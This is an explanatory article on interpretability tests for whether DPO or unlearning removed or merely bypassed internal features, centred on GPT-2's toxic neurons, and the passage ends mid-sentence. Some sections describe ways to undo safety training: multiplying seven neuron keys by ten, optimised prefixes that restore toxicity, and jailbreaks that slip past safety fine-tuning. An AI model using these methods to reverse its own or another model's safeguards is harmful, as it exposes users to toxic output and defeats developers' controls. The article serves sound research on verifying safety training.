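# Testing whether an internal feature of a neural network was removed or bypassed

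## What it means for a feature to be removed or bypassed

A feature is a property of the input or upcoming output that a neural network represents internally. A language model may have one feature for French text and another for an insult it is about to write. When developers train a model out of an unwanted behaviour, such as writing toxic text, training may remove the feature behind the behaviour. It may instead bypass the feature, so that the model still represents it but no longer uses it to produce its output. The two resulting models can give the same answers to every test prompt, but if the feature was only bypassed, an unusual prompt, a small edit to the weights or a little further training may bring the behaviour back.

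Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, use several tests to tell whether a feature was removed or bypassed. They check whether the feature still activates on inputs that used to trigger it, and whether a small classifier can detect it in the network's activations. They also delete the feature, or copy it in from another run, to see how the output changes, and they try to restore it. Most of the evidence comes from preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, and from machine unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data.

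### Where a feature sits in a transformer

Most large language models today are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. At each layer, it is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each stream separately and adds its result. Because layers only add to the stream, information written early persists unless a later layer cancels it.

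An MLP layer consists of neurons, and each neuron has two vectors of weights. The key vector $k_i$ decides when the neuron fires, and the value vector $v_i$ is what it adds to the stream when it does. For a stream in state $x$, and leaving out a constant term,

$$m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i .$$

Here $b_i$ is the neuron's bias, $m_i$ is its activation, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. The simplest choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The terms "key" and "value" come from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which proposed that each key matches a pattern in the text and that its value promotes the tokens likely to follow. Even a small model has many such pairs. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons in each of its 24 MLP layers, all adding to a stream of 1,024 coordinates.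 Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained this model against toxic text in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*.

A single neuron can serve as a feature. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares neurons treated this way with the output of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split activations into many rarely active parts, and finds the neurons nearly as interpretable. More often, researchers look for a direction in the stream. The larger the dot product of the state with that direction, the more of the feature is present. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect the evidence that features are directions, along with exceptions such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They argue that a claim about linear features is meaningful only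 for a stated model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. One of their examples is a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained on its activations reached only 62 to 75% accuracy when labeling pieces "black or white", but 99% when labeling them "mine or yours". A researcher who tested only for black and white could have concluded that the network had no clean record of the board.

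Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the form of preference training in the central case. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on human preferences without reinforcement learning. Each training example is a prompt $w$ with a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma_{s}\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+ \mid w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_- \mid w)}\right)\right],$$

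where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the original, $\beta$ a scale factor and $\sigma_s$ the logistic function. The loss falls as the preferred continuation gains probability and the rejected one loses it, relative to the frozen copy. Only output probabilities enter the formula. A model that has deleted its toxic features and a model that steers clear of them get the same loss if their probabilities agree.

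### Four questions in one

"Is it gone?" runs together at least four questions, and they can have different answers for the same model.

One question is whether the weights that implement the feature are still there. A neuron's key and value vectors can remain almost unchanged after training even though the neuron does not activate on any prompt tested.

Another question is whether the activations still contain the information. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations to predict whether the feature is present. A successful probe shows that the activations differ between inputs with the feature and inputs without it, but not that the network uses the difference.

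The output depends on a feature if it changes when someone interferes with that feature. An image classifier can stop predicting a class while its hidden layers still distinguish that class from the others. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) reports that several unlearning methods made the forgotten class's final-layer bias negative, so part of their apparent forgetting came from that layer.

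The last question is whether a small change can restore the feature. The restored detector has to respond to the right inputs, not just produce a larger output. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input, to stop outputting one feature, B. In 100 of these models, B shared an axis with another feature, A, but pointed the opposite way. B's score had fallen below zero, so the ReLU set it to zero. Taking the score's absolute value made the output larger, but mostly on inputs that lacked B. An input with B outscored an input without it only about 16% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If they had tested only inputs containing B, the change would have looked like a recovery.

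The definitions used from here on follow from these four answers.

A feature has been *removed* if the network has no more of it, or of the machinery that used it, than expected in a network that never learned it. Small changes should then restore no more of the feature than they would produce in that other network.

*Bypassing* means that the machinery stays in the network but the computation no longer passes through it on the inputs tested. The information usually survives too, and a small change can make the network use the machinery again. The word comes from Lee and colleagues, who concluded that GPT-2's toxic capabilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed". However, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) traced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model, to the toxic neurons.

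*Attenuation* means that the feature still contributes, but weakly. In the autoencoders of Samanta and colleagues, training that could also alter the encoder shrank the vector that carried B from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023. A linear probe had ranked a B input above a non-B input 87% of the time, and this fell to 51%, close to chance. A more flexible probe built from decision trees fell only from 93% to 72%, which shows that some of the signal remained. That signal was fragile, since a little random noise in the hidden state brought the tree probe down to 50% too.

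Much of the unlearning literature uses "suppression" for roughly what is called "bypassing" here, but the terms don't match exactly. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls a class suppressed when the middle layers still encode it but the output masks it. That definition includes a feature that fires as strongly as before but that the last layer cancels, even though nothing in such a network goes around the feature.

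### Why absence needs a reference model

The definition of removal refers to a network that never learned the feature because a model can fail a simpler but stricter standard, that every trace be gone, even if it was fine-tuned without the relevant data. Jang and colleagues set that standard, defining deletion as the complete removal of a class's representations from all layers. They applied it to an image model pretrained on a large general collection and then fine-tuned on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset without the bird pictures. The model scored 0% on birds, but when they pushed the bird features in its middle layers towards their values in the original model, accuracy on birds rose to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. By the strict standard, this model had only suppressed birds. The more likely explanation, which they give themselves, is that pretraining had already supplied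 features good enough to recognise a bird.

Zero is therefore the wrong baseline. Unlearning research instead uses a retain-only model, which is trained without the data to be forgotten. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) proposes reserving the word "unlearning" for success against this reference. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the part to forget. Because training is random, training on $D \setminus F$ yields a distribution of possible models. An unlearning method succeeds if the distribution of models it produces is within a chosen distance of this one. Lower scores on the forgotten material are then not always better. A retain-only model can still give a partly correct answer by using context, while a model that refuses every question scores zero and does not resemble a retain-only model.

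Studies of internal features also use a retain-only model as the reference. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) trains a separate one for each forgetting task before comparing representations. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) scores unlearning on a scale from 0, where the knowledge is intact, to 1, where it is as hard to recover as from the retain-only model.

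For toxicity, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to such a reference. Li, Chen and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-parameter language model, Olmo-1B, on C4, a filtered web corpus, and trained other copies on C4 plus posts from the forum 4chan. They then trained toxicity probes on every attention head. Average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18) in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the C4-only model, though the model with 4chan data had more heads with unusually accurate probes. The C4-only model also produced toxic text. Its outputs on prompts from the ToxiGen dataset scored 41.4 out of 100 for toxicity, against 49.5 for a model with 10% 4chan data. C4 contains some toxic text, so this is an approximate reference. Still, if a model trained on filtered text supports a toxicity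 probe nearly as well as one trained partly on 4chan, a working probe after detoxification does not prove that removal failed.

A retrained model is also an imperfect reference. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) puts "gold standard" in quotation marks when describing retraining, because leaving documents out of the data excludes only what those documents contain. The model can still learn a concept from the remaining data. For example, a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still draw something that looks like him.

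A retain-only model can also have features that the original lacks. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) constructs a dataset in which an easy shortcut predicts the label everywhere, while a harder feature, the product of two inputs, predicts the label in most of the data and the reverse in a small remaining group. The harder feature's two effects cancel, so a network trained on everything uses the shortcut and never learns the product. If the small group is deleted, however small it is, a network trained on the rest comes to rely on the product, and the shortcut becomes insignificant by comparison. Matching the retain-only model can therefore require learning a new feature, and distance from the original model is poor evidence of a match. Since the features a network learns also vary with the random seed, Dolgova and colleagues compare sets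 of models rather than single runs.

Preference training adds a difficulty that more computing power cannot solve. As Yoon and colleagues point out about safety goals in general, "stop being toxic" does not specify a set of documents, so someone has to choose what the reference model should have been trained without. Even when the data is well defined, different datasets can produce exactly the same model, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows, so no one can prove from the weights alone that a given example was never in the training set. "Removed" is therefore best read as a claim about what a network now represents and computes, which leaves its history uncertain.

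### One neuron, two ways to fall silent

A model with a two-coordinate residual stream and one ReLU neuron is small enough to run every test by hand. The neuron has key (1, 0) and bias −0.5, so it fires when the first coordinate exceeds 0.5. Suppose its value vector promotes a toxic word. A triggering input gives the state (0.9, 0.3). The pre-activation, the number that goes into the ReLU, is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the neuron adds 0.4 times its value vector to the stream. A harmless input gives the state (−0.2, 0.3) and a pre-activation of −0.7, so the neuron outputs zero and adds nothing to the stream.

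Now suppose training leaves the neuron unchanged but shifts every state by (−0.5, 0) through small changes in earlier layers. This is a simplified version of the offset that Lee and colleagues describe in GPT-2. The triggering input now arrives at (0.4, 0.3), where the neuron's pre-activation is −0.1, so the neuron does not activate and no longer promotes the toxic word.

A probe on the first coordinate still works. The triggering input is now at 0.4 and the harmless one at −0.7, exactly as far apart as before, and a threshold of zero separates them in both the old model and the new one. A threshold of 0.5 would separate them only in the old model, which is a reason to retrain a probe before concluding that the information is lost.

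Ablation means deleting a component during a run, or replacing it with a neutral value, and measuring the effect. In the original model, ablating the neuron takes away its push towards the toxic word. After the shift it changes nothing on either input, since the neuron was contributing zero already. (In a full network a null result has other possible causes, among them self-repair, in which later components make up for the one that is missing.)

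Activation patching copies a state from one run or model into another. When the old state (0.9, 0.3) replaces the new one, the neuron fires at 0.4, just as it did before training. The neuron still works, but it had stopped receiving states that activate it.

Multiplying the key by 10 makes the neuron fire again without using anything from the old model. The pre-activation becomes 10 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 3.5 on the triggering input and 10 × (−0.7) − 0.5 = −7.5 on the harmless one, so the neuron fires only on the triggering input. This works because of the bias. Without a bias, a larger key would scale the pre-activation but not change its sign, so a silent neuron would stay silent. With the bias fixed at −0.5, the larger key lowers the firing threshold on the first coordinate from 0.5 to 0.05. In terms of the states before training, that threshold is 0.55, close to its original value.

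All the test results are consistent with bypassing. The definition includes "on the inputs tested" because a strong enough trigger can still activate the neuron. Training shifted the two test inputs so that they no longer activate it, but an input that used to reach 1.2 on the first coordinate now reaches 0.7, and the neuron still fires on it, at 0.2.

For comparison, suppose we keep the original model's states but set the key to (0, 0). The pre-activation is then −0.5 for every input. Ablating the silent neuron changes nothing, as in the shifted model. Patching in the old state also changes nothing, because the dot product of any state with a zero key is zero, and multiplying it by ten still gives zero. Raising the bias above zero would activate the neuron, but equally for the harmless and triggering inputs, so it would restore the output without restoring detection. The absolute-value patch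 produces the same false recovery.

Yet the probe still distinguishes the two inputs, which sit at 0.9 and −0.2 on the first coordinate. The part of the network that turned this coordinate into a toxic word is gone, but the coordinate still separates the inputs. Whether the feature counts as removed depends on how a network that never learned the behaviour represents them. If that network also separates them along the first coordinate, perhaps because it needs the distinction to process text, then nothing is left to remove. If it would put both inputs at the same position, the information is left over from the learned behaviour, and another neuron could learn to use it.

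However, a failed attempt at scaling does not prove removal. Suppose training had attenuated the feature by keeping the key and shrinking the first coordinate to a twentieth of its size. The triggering input would sit at 0.045, and a key ten times larger would give 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, which is still too low to activate the feature. A key 12 times larger would activate it. The experimenter chooses how large a change still counts as small, and the retain-only model is again the sensible guide.

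Between the shifted states and the zeroed key, firing, probing and ablation give the same verdicts. Only patching and scaling tell the two apart.

| Test | States shifted by (−0.5, 0) | Key set to (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the triggering input (0.4 before training) | 0 | 0 |
| Probe on the first coordinate | Succeeds: 0.4 against −0.7 | Succeeds: 0.9 against −0.2 |
| Ablating the neuron | No change | No change |
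| Patching in the old triggering state | Fires at 0.4 | Silent |
| Multiplying the key by 10 | Fires at 3.5, on the triggering input only | Silent on both inputs |
| Verdict | Bypassed | Machinery removed; the information needs a reference model |

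## Whether the feature still fires on inputs that used to trigger it

The most direct test is to give the trained model the inputs that used to activate the feature and see whether they still do. The researcher uses only the original model to select inputs on which the feature was active and the unwanted behaviour followed. The researcher then runs both models on these inputs, records the feature's activation at every token, and compares the weights that implement the feature in each model, which for an MLP neuron are its key vector, bias and value vector.

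When a neuron stops firing on inputs that used to trigger it, its weights can help explain why. If its key or value vector no longer resembles the original, training has probably dismantled the neuron. If the weights are almost the same, the states that reach the neuron have changed, as in the shifted model of the worked example. If the neuron fires as strongly as before but the behaviour is gone, later layers must be cancelling its output or have stopped using it.

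Both models need to read the same text. If each model writes its own continuation, the detoxified model will soon be reading cleaner text, and a neuron that responds to insults will fire less on that text even if training never changed the neuron. The researcher also has to confirm that the neuron fired in the original model, which can't be assumed.

### The toxic neurons of GPT-2

The verdict of "bypassed" comes from a comparison of this kind that Lee and colleagues ran on GPT-2 medium. To find the neurons, they trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe's input was the last layer's residual stream, averaged over each comment's tokens, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Its weights form a vector that gives a direction for toxicity in the residual stream. They then searched the MLP layers for the value vectors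 most closely aligned with this vector and kept 128.

Multiplying a neuron's value vector by the token embeddings ranks the vocabulary by how strongly the neuron promotes each token. Neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", and neuron 771 in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

The triggering inputs were 1,199 prompts from the "challenge" part of the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, which lead language models to write extremely toxic text. Perspective API, an automated service that estimates how toxic a reader would find a text, gave GPT-2's continuations an average score of 0.453 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting a multiple of neuron 770's value vector from the last layer's stream lowered the score to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245, so both directions affected the original model's output.

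Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences for the preference training. In each pair, GPT-2's ordinary continuation was preferred, and one they had pushed towards toxicity with the probe was rejected. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. On the 1,199 prompts, toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

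The weights had hardly changed. Every parameter, including the toxic keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier value. That threshold alone is loose, since it allows a rotation of eight degrees, but the norms also differed by less than 0.00001 on average.

After training, the mean activations of the leading toxic neurons dropped, measured over 20 generated tokens per prompt. Some of the drop may come from the cleaner text that the trained model writes, but Lee and colleagues also made comparisons that avoid this problem. They took 295 prompts after which the original model's next word was a particular swear word, and found that the trained model's layers promoted this word far less at the same position. They also compared the two models' states at layer 19 for the same prompts. Training had shifted the states in a consistent direction, and many of them no longer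 activated neuron 770.

The offset in the worked example imitated this shift. Lee and colleagues traced the shift to the value vectors of earlier layers, most of which had moved in the opposite direction. This happens because GPT-2's activation function, the GELU, is a smooth relative of the ReLU that gives a small negative number where the ReLU gives zero. An inactive neuron therefore multiplies its value vector by a small negative number, so if training moves the value vector one way, the neuron's contribution to the stream moves slightly the other way. Each contribution is tiny, but 77,824 MLP neurons come before layer 19, and most of them are inactive on any given input, so their contributions add up to something close to a constant shift.

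### What scaling the keys changes

Lee and colleagues found the toxic neurons intact and tried to reactivate them. From GPT-2 medium's 98,304 MLP neurons, they chose the seven whose value vectors were most aligned with the probe and multiplied their keys by ten. This was enough to undo the detoxification, raising toxicity from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above the original model's 0.453. Perplexity stayed at 23.3, which suggests that the scaled neurons remained mostly inactive on ordinary text.

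They attribute this to a larger key widening the region of states in which the neuron fires. As the worked example showed, that can happen only if the neuron has a bias, which their equations omit.

The neurons in GPT-2 do have biases, though. With a bias $b$ and a key multiplied by $\alpha$, the neuron fires when

$$k \cdot x > -\frac{b}{\alpha}.$$

The worked example had a negative bias, so the larger key lowered the threshold. With a bias of +0.5, making the key ten times larger would raise the threshold from −0.5 to −0.05 and shrink the firing region. Scaling up a key therefore widens the firing region only when the neuron's bias is negative.

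The recovery could also have happened without any silent neuron firing again. A neuron with a lower mean activation may still fire on some tokens, and on those tokens scaling its key by ten makes its output roughly ten times larger. The toxicity score cannot distinguish between these explanations, but counting the tokens on which the seven neurons fire before and after scaling would.

### How much of the change the toxic neurons account for

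In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, asked how much of the drop in toxicity comes from the toxic neurons activating less. They used the same prompts and preference pairs on four models: GPT-2 medium, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They scored toxicity with a different classifier, Detoxify, so their GPT-2 numbers are not comparable with the earlier ones.

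They patched the original model by setting the 256 neurons most aligned with the toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO. If lower activations in these neurons explained the detoxification, the patched model should have been about as non-toxic as the DPO model, but its toxicity was much closer to the original model's. The table's percentages are the share of DPO's toxicity reduction that each patch reproduced.

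| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 (23.9%) | 0.139 (121%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 (16.5%) | 0.138 (117%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 (3.1%) | 0.278 (85%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 (2.5%) | 0.260 (94%) |

Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter definition, counting a neuron as toxic only if the ten tokens it promotes most include a toxic word. This left between 3 and 59 neurons per model. Patching only those neurons reproduced even less of the reduction, 19.7% in GPT-2 and less than 2% in each of the other models.

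The rest of the effect came from small changes throughout the MLP layers. For each neuron, Yang and colleagues calculated how much less it pushed the stream towards toxicity after training:

$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\mathrm{pre}} v_i^{\mathrm{pre}} - m_i^{\mathrm{dpo}} v_i^{\mathrm{dpo}}\right) \cdot \frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the neuron's average activation, $v_i$ its value vector and $W$ the probe's direction. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons, depending on the model, pushed less towards toxicity, and the rest pushed more. These opposing changes largely cancel, leaving a net reduction.

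Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that pushed less into four groups, based on whether the neuron's value vector points towards toxicity (T) or away from it (A), and whether its average activation before training was positive (P) or negative (N). Each group is named by its two letters, in that order.

| Group | Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Typical change under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
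| TP | towards toxicity | positive | falls |
| TN | towards toxicity | negative | becomes more negative |
| AP | away from toxicity | positive | rises |
| AN | away from toxicity | negative | rises towards zero |

Neurons in the AN group point away from toxicity but have negative activations. A negative activation reverses a neuron's value vector, so these neurons push towards toxicity. Bringing their activations closer to zero weakens that push.

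When Yang and colleagues patched all four groups at once, toxicity fell more than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. The patch can reduce toxicity more than DPO because it leaves out the neurons that DPO made more toxic. Patching only those neurons raised toxicity in every model, from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2.

The match with DPO is good evidence that DPO works mainly through MLP activations, but it does not establish that the four groups are separate mechanisms. The groups cover every possible combination of the two signs, so together they are all the MLP neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell, which is more than half of all MLP neurons. The patch also did some damage that DPO did not. In GPT-2, a score for overlap with real Wikipedia text fell from 0.193 to 0.170 with the patch, whereas after DPO it was 0.195.

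The TP group matters most for the firing test because its neurons promoted toxicity, were active before training and contributed less afterwards. Patching this whole group accounts for 41% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2, but only 7% in Gemma, 3% in Llama and 2% in Mistral. When Yang and colleagues added the groups one after another, AN produced the largest step in every model except Llama, although the size of each step depends on the order. A researcher who looked only for neurons that used to fire and had stopped would have missed the AN group.

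Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment that used no activations from the DPO model. They changed about 55% of the original model's neurons by 1% each, lowering the activations of those that point towards toxicity and raising the activations of those that point away from it. Toxicity was at or below the DPO level in all four models, but the overlap score fell again. Very small changes are therefore enough to detoxify a model if they are spread across many neurons and have the right signs.

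### Restoring a behaviour and explaining its loss

Changing seven neurons can restore toxicity after DPO, even though 256 neurons account for less than a quarter of the reduction. Both results can hold because the change that restores toxicity can be larger than the change DPO made to the same neurons. Suppose toxicity depends linearly on the activations and DPO lowers it by 10 units. One toxic neuron adds 5 units of toxicity per unit of activation, but DPO lowers its activation by only 0.2, which accounts for 1 unit of the reduction. Another 9,000 neurons account for 0.001 units each, or 9 in all. Raising the toxic neuron's activation by 2 would restore all 10 units, although it accounted for only a tenth of the reduction.

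Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, manually lowered the activations of 36 neurons in mGPT, a multilingual model with 196,608 MLP neurons, and average toxicity across 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. A large enough change to the activations of a few neurons can therefore control toxicity, but how much training changed those activations has to be measured separately.

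The toxic neurons in GPT-2 can therefore fairly be called "bypassed", because they are still there but fire less. Bypassing them explains only part of how the model became less toxic, and very little of the change in the three larger models.

Researchers also differ on whether DPO affects toxic neurons more than others. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a neuron's change in activation and its alignment with the toxicity probe (0.004 or less in every model) and concluded that the changes were largely random. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, plotted the size of the change against alignment and found a U shape. The neurons that pointed most strongly towards or away from toxicity changed most, and those with little alignment either way hardly changed. Both findings can be true,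 because a U-shaped relationship can have a linear correlation near zero, especially when increases and decreases cancel out.

Sepahvand and colleagues found the same pattern for two other training methods. One is their own method, REPO, which trains the model until a small classifier can no longer distinguish its internal states on toxic text from those on harmless text. REPO changed the most toxic neurons considerably more than DPO did. Since they compared the models on the same toxic text, less toxic continuations cannot explain the difference.

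### Triggers that the prompts leave out

A neuron that doesn't fire on a thousand prompts may still fire on others. The toxic neurons in mGPT are a mild example. Li, Yong and Bach identified them with English prompts, then recorded their activations in 17 languages. Before DPO training, prompts in many of the other languages also activated them. Training on only English pairs lowered the activations in all 17 languages, and the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

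However, the reduction in toxicity varied by language and was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. It correlated (0.73) with how well the model's internal states matched sentences in each language to their English translations. Testing only English prompts would not have shown this variation.

Prompts optimised against the model are a harder test. Sepahvand and colleagues froze the weights of a DPO-trained GPT-2 medium and searched for prefixes that would make its hidden states resemble those of the original model. These prefixes raised toxicity on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts from 0.224 to 0.660. The original model had scored 0.513 without any prefix, so the prefixes probably added some toxicity themselves. The same attack on Gemma-2B raised the score only from 0.244 to 0.269. Results from a fixed set of prompts can therefore be badly misleading for some models, even if they are fairly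 accurate for others.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for such gaps. The researchers trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each instruction pairs a task with an object, as in "design a cycle" or "design a bomb". They then applied three kinds of safety training, including DPO, and made parallel measurements on Llama models.

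The safety training changed the MLP weights slightly so that they sent unsafe inputs into their null space, the set of directions that a matrix maps to zero. Jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around safety training, produced activations close to those of safe inputs, so the weight change did not affect how the model processed them. Safety training is most likely to work on ordinary triggering inputs, so a test that uses only these will tend to make a feature look more thoroughly suppressed than it is.

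### Averages that hide firing

Most before-and-after comparisons report a neuron's mean activation, which can hide rare but strong firing. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 4 on 2% of tokens and −0.05 on the rest, its mean is about 0.03. If training halves the number of tokens on which it fires, the mean drops to about −0.01. The neuron then appears to have stopped firing, but it still has an activation of 4 on 1% of tokens. In continuations of 20 tokens, that is about one firing for every five continuations, and a single word can make a continuation toxic.

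In GPT-2 medium, 87% of MLP neurons have a negative average activation on the toxic prompts. Yang and colleagues found that most of the 100 neurons most aligned with the toxicity probe averaged slightly below zero both before and after DPO. The means alone would suggest that these neurons weren't firing before DPO, so DPO could not have stopped them. Li, Yong and Bach kept only neurons whose average activation was above zero on English prompts, which reduced their 100 candidates to 36. This excludes neurons that never fired, but it also excludes any that fire rarely but strongly. Reporting how often each neuron fires, and its peak activation, would distinguish these two kinds.

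Averaging also affects the patching results. Holding a toxic neuron at its average post-DPO activation removes any occasional strong firing that survived training. If anything, this should exaggerate the toxic neurons' share of the effect, so averaging is unlikely to explain the low percentages.

Newer models make the word "firing" itself less clear. In Llama, Gemma and Mistral, each neuron has two input vectors, and its activation is the product

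$$m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\,(w_i \cdot x).$$

The first factor is a gate that opens when the state matches the key, and the second can be positive or negative. When the gate is open and the second factor is negative, the activation can be large and negative, and the neuron then pushes strongly against its value vector. About half of the neurons in these three models have negative average activations. A gated toxic neuron may promote toxic words on some inputs and suppress them on others, so its mean activation may be near zero even though it is active on both. For such neurons, the researcher needs to record the gate and the sign of the output separately.

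### The same firing in a different role

A neuron can also fire as it did before training while its effect on the output changes. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, a 2026 paper on refusal, compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. In both, late-layer neurons showed similar differences in activation between contrasting prompts. Intervening on these neurons did not change the base models' behaviour. In the instruction-trained models, which ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, intervening on fewer than 0.1% of MLP activations cut refusals by more than half.

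If training can connect a neuron to a behaviour without changing its firing much, it can presumably disconnect one in the same way. Continued firing therefore doesn't prove that the behaviour still depends on the neuron, and ablation is the natural next test. A neuron can also start responding to something new, so it helps to compare the inputs that activate it most strongly in each model, as well as its activation on the old triggers.

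### Features that spread over many components

Using a list of toxic neurons relies on the weak assumption that toxicity sits in those neurons. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, looked for layers where toxic inputs produced much larger gradients than neutral ones. In TinyLlama these were among the first seven layers, and in Llama-3.2-3B they were layers 19 to 23. In both models they included attention layers as well as MLP layers.

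Editing the MLP layers lowered the rate of unsafe output by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B. Editing the attention layers alone raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points, respectively. A survey of only MLP neurons would miss whatever the attention layers contribute, and a list of layers from one model is a poor guide to which layers matter in another.

In GPT-2's MLP layers, whether a neuron counts as toxic depends on which kind of toxicity the researcher measures. Yang and colleagues extracted the three main directions from 128 toxic value vectors. These corresponded, in order, to strong swearing, milder insults and sexual terms. Of the value vectors they checked, 74.7% pointed towards toxicity along at least one of these directions and away from it along another. After DPO, a similar proportion had become less toxic along one direction and more toxic along another. A single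 probe averages over these differences and gives each neuron one label.

### Sparse autoencoders from before the training

Because features are spread across neurons, many researchers track the latents of a sparse autoencoder rather than individual neurons. The autoencoder splits an activation into latents, each of which is rarely active and ideally corresponds to a single feature. But researchers usually train the autoencoder on one model, and this test compares two, the model before the change and the model after it.

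For a state $h$, latent $j$ has the activation $\sigma(h \cdot w_j + b_j)$. If training adds an offset $\delta$ to every state, as DPO did in GPT-2, the input to $\sigma$ changes by $\delta \cdot w_j$ for each latent. Some latents will stop firing and others will start, even if the model still distinguishes the same inputs as before. A feature can also seem to have disappeared if training moves it to a new direction, because the old autoencoder may have no latent for it there.

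In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) used existing autoencoders in this way to examine machine unlearning. They tracked recognition latents, which respond to whether the model knows the person named in the text. To find them, they fed the original model the names of real and invented people and counted how often each latent fired at the last token of the name. Latents that fired mostly for real people are "known" latents, and those that fired mostly for invented people are "unknown" ones.

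The firing test can also check whether the "unknown" latents activate. If a model had never learned about Stephen King, his name should activate them and leave the "known" latents inactive. This second check stands in for comparison with a retain-only model, one trained without the data about that person, which would take far too much compute to train for every person.

Yamashita and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B forget 20 people by gradient ascent, which trains a model to make given text less likely. They stopped when the model answered none of the test questions correctly or after 200 rounds of training. Gradient ascent partly suppressed the "known" latents but did not activate the "unknown" ones.

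A second measure was the share of tokens related to the person among the 50 tokens most promoted by the state at the person's name. This share hardly changed. The measure does not use the autoencoder, so the first result is less likely to be an artefact of applying an old autoencoder to a new model. By both measures, a model that no longer gave correct answers still processed the person's name more like that of a known person than an unknown one.

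Their own unlearning method did better on both measures, silencing the "known" latents and activating the "unknown" ones. The change in latents is weak evidence of forgetting, because the method trains the model to produce it. The fall in related tokens is stronger evidence, because the training did not target it directly. In a separate evaluation, they stopped training before it could damage other knowledge. Accuracy on questions about the forgotten people fell from 81.1% to 46.8%, so much of the knowledge was still accessible at that point.

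### Crosscoders and features that only seem to vanish

A crosscoder avoids the mismatch by fitting one set of latents to both models. For each input, it computes a single activation $f_j$ for latent $j$. It also learns two vectors for the latent, $d_j^{A}$ to reconstruct model A's state and $d_j^{B}$ to reconstruct model B's. If the length of $d_j^{B}$ is near zero, the latent appears to exist only in model A. If A is a model before training and B is the same model after training, such a latent looks like a feature that training removed.

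Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that this reading is often wrong. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and studied latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 of them, and most were not specific to the chat model. The cause was the penalty that keeps the number of active latents small,

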